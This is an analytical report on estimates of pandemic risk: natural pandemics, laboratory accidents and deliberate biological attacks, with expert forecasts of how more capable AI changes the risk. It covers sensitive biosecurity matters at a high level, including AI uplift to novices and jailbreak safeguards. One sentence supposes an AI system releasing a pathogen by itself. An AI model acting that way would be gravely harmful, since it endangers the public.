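For planning purposes, 1% to 3% is a fair summary of the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, but it is not a confidence interval. The expected number of deaths is much less certain. The estimates in the table range from 240,000 to 2.5 million a year, mainly because they treat the largest pandemics differently.

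### Averages that depend on the largest events

The sizes of pandemics have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events cause most of the deaths. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, about half of all respiratory outbreaks kill around 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million cause 68% of all the deaths.

The average death toll approaches a limit only if pandemics become rarer quickly enough as they get larger. On the curve by Fan and colleagues, about 40% of the pandemics above a given very large size are more than twice that size. Each doubling of the largest size counted therefore adds about 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 times as many expected deaths as the previous doubling, so the total approaches a limit.

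The share is 61% on the curve by Marani and colleagues. Each doubling then adds about 1.2 times as many expected deaths as the one before, so the average is infinite unless someone chooses a point where the curve stops.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found an even heavier tail. They compiled data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for about 137.5 million deaths, nearly 40% of the total. Leaving it out lowers the average to about 3 million, while the median hardly changes.

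Cirillo and Taleb measured the tail with a parameter, ξ (xi). For large x, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), and the average death toll is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. They estimated ξ at 1.62 from the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people.

An infinite average can't be literally true, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. To deal with this, Cirillo and Taleb converted each death toll y into a new value z before fitting the tail:

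z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population. A toll of 100 million barely changes, becoming about 101 million, but a toll close to the whole population becomes enormous. This lets them fit a tail with no upper limit, then convert the result back to actual deaths, which can't exceed the world's population. For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. They call the higher number a "shadow mean" because it includes epidemics that could happen but haven't yet.

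They conclude that averages of past epidemics understate the risk, and that governments should plan for extremes. Their example to follow is Dutch flood protection, where engineers set the height of a dyke by the highest expected sea levels rather than the average.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found the evidence for such a heavy tail inconclusive. A heavy tail could fit the data, but distributions without a fat tail, such as a truncated log-normal, could fit equally well. A log-normal distribution has a finite average even with no upper limit on deaths.

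Corral's objection is strong because the estimate of ξ is very uncertain. It comes from about 25 epidemics and has a standard error of 0.52, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6. That includes values below 1, for which the average is finite. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, the estimate stayed above 1 each time. But this check tests for errors in the recorded tolls, and the small number of large epidemics is a bigger problem.

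The practical importance of the dispute is easy to see by changing how an estimate treats the largest pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues tried several cut-offs, and the results of Madhav and colleagues can be split by size:

| Treatment of the largest pandemics | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues, cut-off halved | about 160,000 |
| Glennerster and colleagues, main estimate | about 240,000 |
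| Glennerster and colleagues, cut-off doubled | about 300,000 |
| Glennerster and colleagues, no cut-off short of human extinction | about 590,000 |
| Madhav and colleagues, all respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million |
| Madhav and colleagues, without those above 100 million deaths | about 1.4 million |
| Madhav and colleagues, without those above 50 million deaths | about 0.8 million |

Removing the cut-off more than doubles the first estimate, even though it adds only events far more extreme than any in the data. Glennerster and colleagues justify the cut-off by arguing that the fitted curve must stop being accurate at some unknown point before it reaches extinction. They call their choice conservative, meaning that it probably underestimates the losses.

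We have no strong reason to expect the curve to continue smoothly at such sizes. Madhav and colleagues point out that a massive pandemic could lead governments to take far more drastic measures than usual, which would save lives, or could cause society to collapse, which would kill many more people. We can't tell from data on smaller epidemics which is more likely.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for the probability of a pandemic of a size that has already occurred than for any average death toll. Some models of AI risk multiply the probability of an attack by a typical pandemic death toll, so their results have the same weakness. Giving probabilities for several death tolls is more informative because readers can then see how much of the expected harm comes from unprecedented events.

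### Why past rates may not hold

All of these estimates assume that the future will resemble some part of the past, but several things have changed. Travel is the clearest example. In 1700 an infected traveller would usually have recovered or died before reaching another continent. In 2003 one guest with SARS at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people, six of whom flew to five countries. Outbreaks started in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days.

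Contact with animals has probably increased too, as people clear forests and keep more livestock. A warmer climate pushes wild species into new areas, where they can exchange viruses with each other and infect people. Wars make outbreaks harder to detect and control. The number of recorded outbreaks has also risen, though better detection could explain much of the increase.

Medicine and public works, by contrast, make severe epidemics less likely. Antibiotics have made large plague epidemics unlikely, clean water has largely stopped cholera in richer countries, and hospitals save many patients who would once have died. Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is about 0.55% for the years around 1918 and 0.11% for today. If these estimates are right, medicine and sanitation have so far reduced the risk more than growing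 travel and animal contact have raised it. But the estimates are based on deaths rather than infections, and changes in record-keeping affect the older ones.

Medicine may change the sizes of epidemics as well as their number. Marani and colleagues assume that the share of epidemics that become very large is the same today as it was between 1600 and 1945. Antibiotics do little against a new virus, and vaccines take time. After the COVID-19 virus was discovered, it took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. If modern medicine prevents most moderate epidemics but arrives too late to stop the fastest ones, then a larger share of the remaining epidemics will be severe, and the estimate of 0.8% a year is too low. Faster vaccine production could have the opposite effect.

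The possible changes in pandemic risk are large compared with the differences between the models. Marani and colleagues calculated that if new epidemics became three times as frequent, which they consider possible within decades, a 1918-scale event would occur once in 292 years instead of once in 877. Madhav and colleagues kept the risk constant when they calculated probabilities for the next 25 years, but they believe it is more likely to rise than fall.

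Waiting for more data won't settle the annual probability of a COVID-scale pandemic soon. The chance of going six years without another one is 94% if the annual probability is 1%, and 83% if it is 3%, so the absence of another since COVID-19 began is almost no evidence for one rate over the other.

Official estimates are no more precise. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the next five years and combines past events, modelling and expert judgement. Analysts write a worst plausible scenario for each threat and place its probability in one of five bands, each about five times as high as the one below. According to Pulse's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats*, influenza and coronavirus pandemics are each in the 5% to 25% band, which is 1.0% to 5.6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Severity is also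 loosely defined, because the agency's highest category for deaths, "catastrophic", starts at 5,001 in the UK, far fewer than COVID-19 killed there.

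## What does history say about epidemics caused by people?

Estimating how often people cause epidemics requires evidence other than simulations of natural pandemics. Far more of that evidence concerns accidents than attacks. Laboratory workers catch infections at work every year, and at least one pandemic very probably began with a human mistake, but attacks with dangerous pathogens are rare.

### The 1977 influenza pandemic

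In May 1977 an influenza virus appeared in three parts of northern China at almost the same time and then spread around the world. It was nearly identical to strains that had circulated around 1950 and later died out. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass between people, and 27 years of unnoticed spread would have left many changes, so the virus had almost certainly been stored in a freezer for those years.

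The 1977 H1N1 flu mostly infected people aged 26 or under, because older people had already been exposed to related strains. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of cadets fell ill within nine days.

Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared three explanations for the strain's return. They think a deliberate release is unlikely but can't rule it out. The Soviet Union had a large secret biological weapons programme, but experts don't believe it seriously pursued influenza.

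WHO dismissed the possibility of a laboratory accident at the time because Soviet and Chinese laboratories said that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years. The laboratories had an obvious motive to say this. The three starting points are better evidence against a single accident.

Rozo and Gronvall favour the explanation that a vaccine trial went wrong. Scientists in both countries had been testing live influenza vaccines, and a swine flu scare in 1976 had revived interest in this type of virus. Many of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, as viruses weakened for vaccines typically do. A leading Chinese virologist later told a colleague that the virus came from trials involving several thousand military recruits.

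Researchers still disagree about the virus's exact origin. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* treats a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial as the two most likely origins. The difference matters for laboratory safety, but not for a count of human-caused pandemics, because people reintroduced the virus either way.

Whether 1977 belongs in that count depends more on the severity threshold. Rozo and Gronvall give a US death rate of about 5 per 100,000, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. If that rate held worldwide, the virus killed about 210,000 people. A threshold of 100,000 deaths would then include 1977, but it would also include most influenza seasons.

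### Two lists of accidents

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events in which research or deliberate use exposed people or animals to a dangerous pathogen, or could have done so. Only six entries in the table are deliberate acts, and several of those are allegations. Most of the others are accidents in research laboratories, such as a needle injury or a sample that turned out to be more dangerous than its label indicated. The 1977 pandemic is the only event on the list that spread around the world.

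Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 (80%) led to cases in the community and 29 led to deaths. The 80% figure does not apply to laboratory accidents in general, because Dhawan and colleagues were looking for leaks that had caused outbreaks. Manheim and Lewis, by contrast, also included workers who never fell ill.

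One of the largest outbreaks in the newer list began in Venezuela in 1995 and spread to Colombia. The virus, which is carried by mosquitoes and mainly affects horses, infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. Many investigators concluded that it had probably escaped from a laboratory, because it matched a strain laboratories were using at the time. This was a major human-caused epidemic by number of cases, but a threshold of even 1,000 deaths would exclude it.

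Both lists miss most small accidents, because workers who fear blame, laboratories that fear losing money, and governments that fear embarrassment often don't report them. Manheim and Lewis point out that a review of the medical literature had found only three of their 71 events. They found many others because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, had requested American records covering 2003 to 2006, which partly explains why events on their list cluster in those years.

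They also describe an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories covering 2007 to 2012. It found 74 to 95 infections in addition to the three that had been publicly reported. On those figures, only 3% to 4% of infections had become public.

This makes it risky to calculate the chance that an accident leads to a pandemic. One pandemic in 71 events is 1.4%, but a needle injury is much easier to miss than a pandemic. If the Belgian share applied to the whole list, there would have been roughly 2,000 events, making the ratio 1 in 2,000. Belgium is a small sample and its survey included hospital laboratories, so the corrected ratio only illustrates how far off the first one could be.

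### Why estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic differ so much

The best-known dispute is about experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Scientists run them to learn which natural viruses might become dangerous to people. Critics worry about pathogens that don't currently circulate in people but could be very contagious and very deadly. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) call these "potential pandemic pathogens" in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*.

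The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from one high-containment laboratory in two steps:

pandemics per laboratory-year = worker infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection starts a pandemic

One estimate of the risk from laboratories starts with US reports for 2004 to 2010, which recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Multiplying that rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection starts a pandemic gives about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, the range quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments. Lynn Klotz's estimate of the chance that a release into the community starts a pandemic, about 15%, falls within the 5% to 60% range.

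Ron Fouchier, a virologist who runs such experiments in the Netherlands, started from the same data and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower.

Fouchier's figure is much lower because he credits his laboratory's special precautions with reducing the risk. *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) describes closed cabinets, protective clothing, staff who always work in pairs when handling animals, and vaccination against the virus they study. These measures surely make his laboratory safer than average, but how much safer is disputed.

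Multiplying the effects of several precautions is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five precautions each stop 90% of infections. If they fail independently, together they cut the risk 100,000-fold. But if one mistake in a thousand defeats all five, the reduction is only about 1,000-fold, however good each precaution is.

Such a mistake happened in 2004, when workers at Boston University caught a dangerous bacterium because they thought they were handling a harmless variety and had no reason to take the right precautions. Manheim and Lewis also cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. A figure like 33 billion years is hard to justify when investigators often can't explain how workers became infected.

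None of the US laboratory infections from 2004 to 2010 involved a virus, but the rate for influenza work could still be close to the 0.2% per laboratory-year that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), they point out that zero infections are consistent with a rate of up to three divided by the number of laboratory-years, or about 0.15% here. They add that laboratories in several other countries did have accidental infections with viruses.

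The total risk also depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered in this way as of 2017. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the combined risk would be 0.14% to 1.4% a year.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific made a separate estimate for the United States. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled it to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research is done in the United States.

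| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% a year |
| The same, multiplied by 14 | All 14 laboratories | 0.14% to 1.4% a year |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in US research | 0.002% to 0.1% a year |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% a year |
| Fouchier | His own experiments | once in 33 billion years |

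Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable for an average laboratory, though it may well be too high for one as careful as Fouchier's. Better records of laboratory infections would narrow the range only partly, because most of its width comes from uncertainty about the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic.

### How COVID-19 changes the rate

Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the available evidence favoured spillover from animals. The group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested.

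American agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy does so with low confidence, as has the CIA since January 2025. In 2023, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. The White House endorsed the laboratory explanation in April 2025.

These confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities, so an analyst has to choose a probability separately. The next table shows how the rate of human-caused pandemics over the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 depends on that choice.

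| Treatment of COVID-19 | Rate if 1977 counts | Rate if 1977 does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.25% a year | none seen |
| 20% chance of an accident | 1.5% a year | 0.25% a year |
| 50% chance of an accident | 1.9% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Accident | 2.5% a year | 1.25% a year |

If the 1977 flu counts as an epidemic caused by people, counting COVID-19 as another would at most double the rate. That change is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few events, since the 95% interval for a single event in 80 years runs from 0.03% to 7% a year.

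The origin of Covid-19 matters far more for expected deaths. The pandemic caused roughly 27 million excess deaths. If it began with an accident, human-caused pandemics killed an average of about 340,000 people a year over the 80-year period. If the probability of an accident is 20%, the expected toll is about 68,000 a year. If Covid-19 had a natural origin, the only human-caused pandemic in the period was the mild one of 1977.

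Anyone who uses a weighted figure also has to adjust the natural rate, because adding the full natural rate to the full accident rate counts COVID-19 twice. Counting COVID-19 as an accident lowers the number of natural pandemics since 1900 from five to four, and the rate from 3.9% to 3.1% a year.

Dhawan and colleagues looked for features that past laboratory outbreaks had in common, such as an unusual strain or official delay. They say their list can suggest hypotheses but can't establish an origin. All seven cases they studied in detail were laboratory outbreaks, so the study can't show how often natural outbreaks have the same features, though official delay, at least, is common in both.

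### Attempts, hoaxes and attacks

Counts of deliberate attacks depend on how serious an incident must be to be included. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001) collects case histories of the illicit use of biological agents since 1900. Manheim and Lewis looked for cases after 1975 that involved a pathogen dangerous enough for their list. Among the terrorist cases Carus describes, they found only one group that qualified, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts in Tokyo in the 1990s failed.

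*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) calls past biological attacks very rare and cites Tin and colleagues (2022), who counted 33 in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. Those attacks killed nine people and injured 806. That is about two attacks every three years, but none caused an epidemic that spread from person to person.

The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database includes plots and attempts to obtain materials as well as attacks, so its totals can't be compared with the 33.

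All such counts miss some foiled or abandoned plots. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts came to light only because its later chemical attack led to a police investigation. Police and intelligence services may also keep a foiled plot secret to protect their sources. On the other hand, counting hoaxes as attacks, such as letters full of harmless powder, makes attempts look far more common than they are.

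Two unusual attacks probably account for most of the injuries and deaths that Tin and colleagues counted, so an average based on their figures mostly reflects those two. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and infected 751 people, none of whom died. That attack probably accounts for more than nine-tenths of the injuries. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, more than half of the nine deaths counted.

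The Global Terrorism Database also has a gap in 1993, the year of Aum Shinrikyo's best-known biological attempt, because the original records were lost.

State attacks are harder to count. Manheim and Lewis include an outbreak in Rhodesia in the late 1970s that infected thousands of people and killed at least 82. They think the pattern of cases strongly suggests a deliberate release by the government, but others dispute this. The disease did not spread from person to person, so the claim that there have been no deliberate epidemics since 1945 depends on counting only outbreaks that spread that way or killed far more people.

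### What AI companies have reported

AI companies can see some activity that never appears in a terrorism database. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases. It believed no private company had published such evidence before.

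Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody was announcing a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and some of the projects had stated medical aims.

Five cases in about eight months can't be turned into a rate of seven or eight a year, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they aren't typical. They also can't be counted alongside Aum Shinrikyo, because they are neither attacks nor confirmed attempts.

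Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Many projects last for months, so multiplying by 12 to get 420 a year would count the same ones repeatedly. The search also covered only one group of users at one company, and the result depends on what its investigators could detect.

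A usable rate would need a fixed definition of an attempt applied to all users over a stated period, an estimate of how many attempts went undetected, and some evidence of intent. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to set a common numerical limit for biological risk from AI, but concluded that there was still too little evidence.

Anthropic's report is still useful because it shows that trained scientists want help from AI models with sensitive research, and that some will hide who they are to get it. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

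### What eighty quiet years can show

Suppose that there has been no deliberate epidemic in the 80 years since the Second World War, using a threshold that excludes Rhodesia. The usual 95% upper bound on the true rate then comes from solving:

exp(−80 × rate) = 0.05

The answer is about 3.7% a year. The next table shows how likely the quiet period would be at that rate and at lower rates.

| True rate per year | Chance of 80 years without a deliberate epidemic |
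|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 79% |
| 1.5% | 30% |
| 3.7% | 5% |

The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a rate of 5% or 10%, but it barely helps to choose between 0.3% and 1.5%. Someone who first thought those two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 72%. Favouring the lower rate by 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without such an epidemic.

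The two rates match the experts' forecasts without and with more capable AI, but the past 80 years can't be used to test the higher forecast, which assumes conditions that did not exist for most of that time. The forecasts also include accidents. If attacks made up half of each, the rates to compare would be 0.15% and 0.75%, and the chances of 80 years without such an attack would be 89% and 55%. The record would then be even weaker evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

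The bound also assumes that somebody would have recognised a deliberate epidemic as deliberate. Health agencies would surely notice a large epidemic, but they might mistake a deliberate one for a natural outbreak. If they had a 50% chance of identifying the cause, the upper bound would double to about 7.5% a year.

### Barriers, or conditions that may not last?

Deliberate epidemics may be rare because starting one is very difficult and few people want to. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups and faced almost no interference, yet its biological attacks failed. Many other groups have tried to develop biological weapons without success. Groups are probably also deterred because an epidemic could kill their own supporters and they couldn't control where it spread.

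Others accept this account of the past but doubt that the barriers will last. US investigators concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a government scientist, who had the training and access that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. This suggests that skill was an important barrier, at least for such attacks, and AI might reduce the skill required. Righetti names three technical barriers that future AI systems could weaken: knowing which pathogens could cause an epidemic, having the laboratory skills, and planning an attack.

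In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks that AI tools already let moderately skilled people do some design work that used to require experts. But he argues that the tools can't invent entirely new viruses, and that nobody can manufacture one without access to essential biological supplies.

The historical record can't show how often serious attempts to start a contagious epidemic would succeed, partly because there have been so few. If 33 such attempts had failed, a success rate above about 9% per attempt would be implausible. But most of the 33 attacks that Tin and colleagues counted were not attempts to start an epidemic. If only three were, success rates of up to 63% would still be plausible. The absence of deliberate epidemics is therefore better evidence that serious attempts have been rare than that they would always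 fail.

If attempts are rare because few people want to cause an epidemic, better tools may add little risk. Many trained biologists already have relevant skills, and none is known to have started an epidemic on purpose. But if people who want to cause one have mostly given up for lack of skill, attempts could rise quickly once that skill is easier to get, and eighty years without a known deliberate epidemic would be little reassurance.

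## What do experts forecast with and without more capable AI?

Most of the past eighty years came before AI could help anyone with biology, so researchers have turned to forecasts to estimate what AI adds to the risk. The best-known forecasts, including the figures of 0.3% and 1.5% a year, come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey that Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025.

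### The 2025 survey

The institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two.

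Experts and superforecasters forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The experts then forecast the same event under 13 hypothetical scenarios in which AI had reached a given capability in the first quarter of 2026. Their median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. Some other scenarios raised it by a similar amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

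The experts gave the 0.3% forecast assuming AI would progress at whatever pace they thought likely, so the figure already includes some risk from AI.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix failed experiments, which people usually learn by working in a laboratory. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, reports that experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly. It also notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

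### The test result came years early

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, two months after the survey closed.

The forecasters couldn't have looked up the score that AI had to beat, because Williams and colleagues measured it only after seeing the survey's results. They worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that had been testing AI models on the same questions. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $37,000 in March 2025 to test how well virologists do in teams. Five teams took the test, and o3 matched the best of them. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

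TIME's headline was that today's AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely", apparently because experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI has passed it. But the experts' forecast reflects everything that passing the test would suggest about the world, as well as anything it would cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert sees a 10% chance that AI is progressing fast and a 90% chance that it is progressing slowly. The risk of an epidemic in 2028 is 1.65% if progress is fast and 0.15% if it is slow, so the expert's overall forecast is 0.3%. AI has a 90% chance of passing the test by early 2026 if progress is fast, and a 1% chance if it is slow. If AI passes by then, the expert becomes 91% sure that progress is fast, and the forecast rises to 1.5%. In this example, the forecast rises only because the expert has learned about the pace of AI progress, and skill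 at the test adds no risk.

An expert may have chosen 1.5% because an early pass would mean rapid AI progress. If the test is easier than the expert assumed, a pass is weaker evidence of rapid progress, and the forecast should rise by less. But AI also progressed faster than most forecasters expected on other tests, so the expert may still have been right.

### What forecasters thought afterwards

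The institute told TIME that it planned to put its questions to the same experts again. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed a different group for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, some months after o3's result became public. The group's 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists again gave a median forecast of 0.3% for 2028.

If forecasters had accepted that passing the test raises the risk to 1.5%, the new median should have been near 1.5%, or slightly higher, because the new question counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage as well as those that kill 100,000 people. The lower median is fairly good evidence that people who knew about the result, or could easily have known, didn't think it had multiplied the risk by five. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had answered both times. Some may also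 have remembered the published figure of 0.3% and stayed close to it.

Parry and colleagues had also asked everyone to predict the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried basic laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models available in mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%.

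Forecasters therefore expected AI to take years longer to answer virologists' questions than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Together, these results make the test a weaker indicator of risk, because a model can evidently do very well on the questions before it helps beginners much. However, the trial used models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

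The same people forecast how the risk would change if the trial were repeated with newer models and had a different result. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI, against 5% without it, their median forecast rose to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%. That is close to the 1.25% forecast in the 2025 survey if half of non-experts could make a virus. The tasks are not identical, but the agreement suggests that the experts in both surveys had similar views on how much practical skill matters.

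### How much safeguards would help

The 2025 survey also asked experts how two kinds of protection would change the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Under the first, the most capable models stay proprietary and AI companies add protections against "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Under the second, major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

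That would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. But screening orders would also make an attack harder for people who don't use AI, so the remaining risk should be compared with the risk in a world that has screening but less capable AI, which is probably below the 0.3% used here. Some of the 89% may therefore be a reduction in risks that existed before more capable AI.

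The forecast also assumes that the protections are in place. This is harder to achieve for AI models than for DNA orders, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, while a government can start requiring DNA screening at any time. So 0.4% is best read as the experts' estimate of what the full package could achieve, not of how likely governments and companies are to adopt it.

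### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about biological risk before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. Participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers kept the questions about the worst biological catastrophes out of these discussions, in case people came up with dangerous ideas, and asked them in separate surveys before and after. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives these medians:

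| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
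| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

For engineered pathogens, the experts' forecast is about 2.5 times the superforecasters' at the 1% threshold and 100 times for extinction. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how severe the worst catastrophes would be. The experts' medians imply that about a third of engineered pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, compared with about one in 80 for the superforecasters' medians. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century, but no epidemic has come close to killing everyone, so base rates are little help in estimating how often a pandemic that severe would lead to extinction.

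For natural pathogens, most teams estimated a historical base rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year for pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity, which would give a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. They then lowered this a great deal, mainly because medicine has improved. The superforecasters' 3.63% is equivalent to about 0.05% a year. The lowest estimate from models of natural pandemics, derived from Marani and colleagues' work, is higher, at 0.1% a year, even though it covers only pandemics that kill at least 130 million people and the tournament's threshold was about 80 million.

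The superforecasters in the tournament also expected two biological attacks by 2050 that each kill more than 1,000 people, and the experts expected 3.4. Williams counts one such case in the twentieth century, Japan's attacks on China, so these forecasts are about seven and twelve times the twentieth-century annual rate. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the superforecasters expected 0.19 by 2050, or about 0.7% a year, while the experts' median was zero.

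The experts' forecast of zero large attacks is hard to reconcile with their other answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted the tournament's forecasts into annual risks and found that the experts expected the risk of an engineered pandemic to nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points. That puts the later risk at about 0.35% a year, or a 7% chance between 2030 and 2050. A risk that high implies more than zero expected large attacks, unless nearly all of it comes from accidents. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts for particular causes, or that the experts had another cause in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself.

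### The 2026 surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher number. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them each other's answers along the way. For the category that includes weapons, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), or 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk.

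This forecast combines biological attacks with cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions".

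The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from May and June 2026, use a far stricter threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers AI-related catastrophes of any kind that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

The next table converts the main results to annual rates, as if the risk were the same every year.

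| Survey | Event | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if AI passes the test | 0.3% or 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028, later 0.2% | 0.3%, later 0.2% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
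| 2022 tournament, biological risk experts | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% by 2100 | 0.14% |
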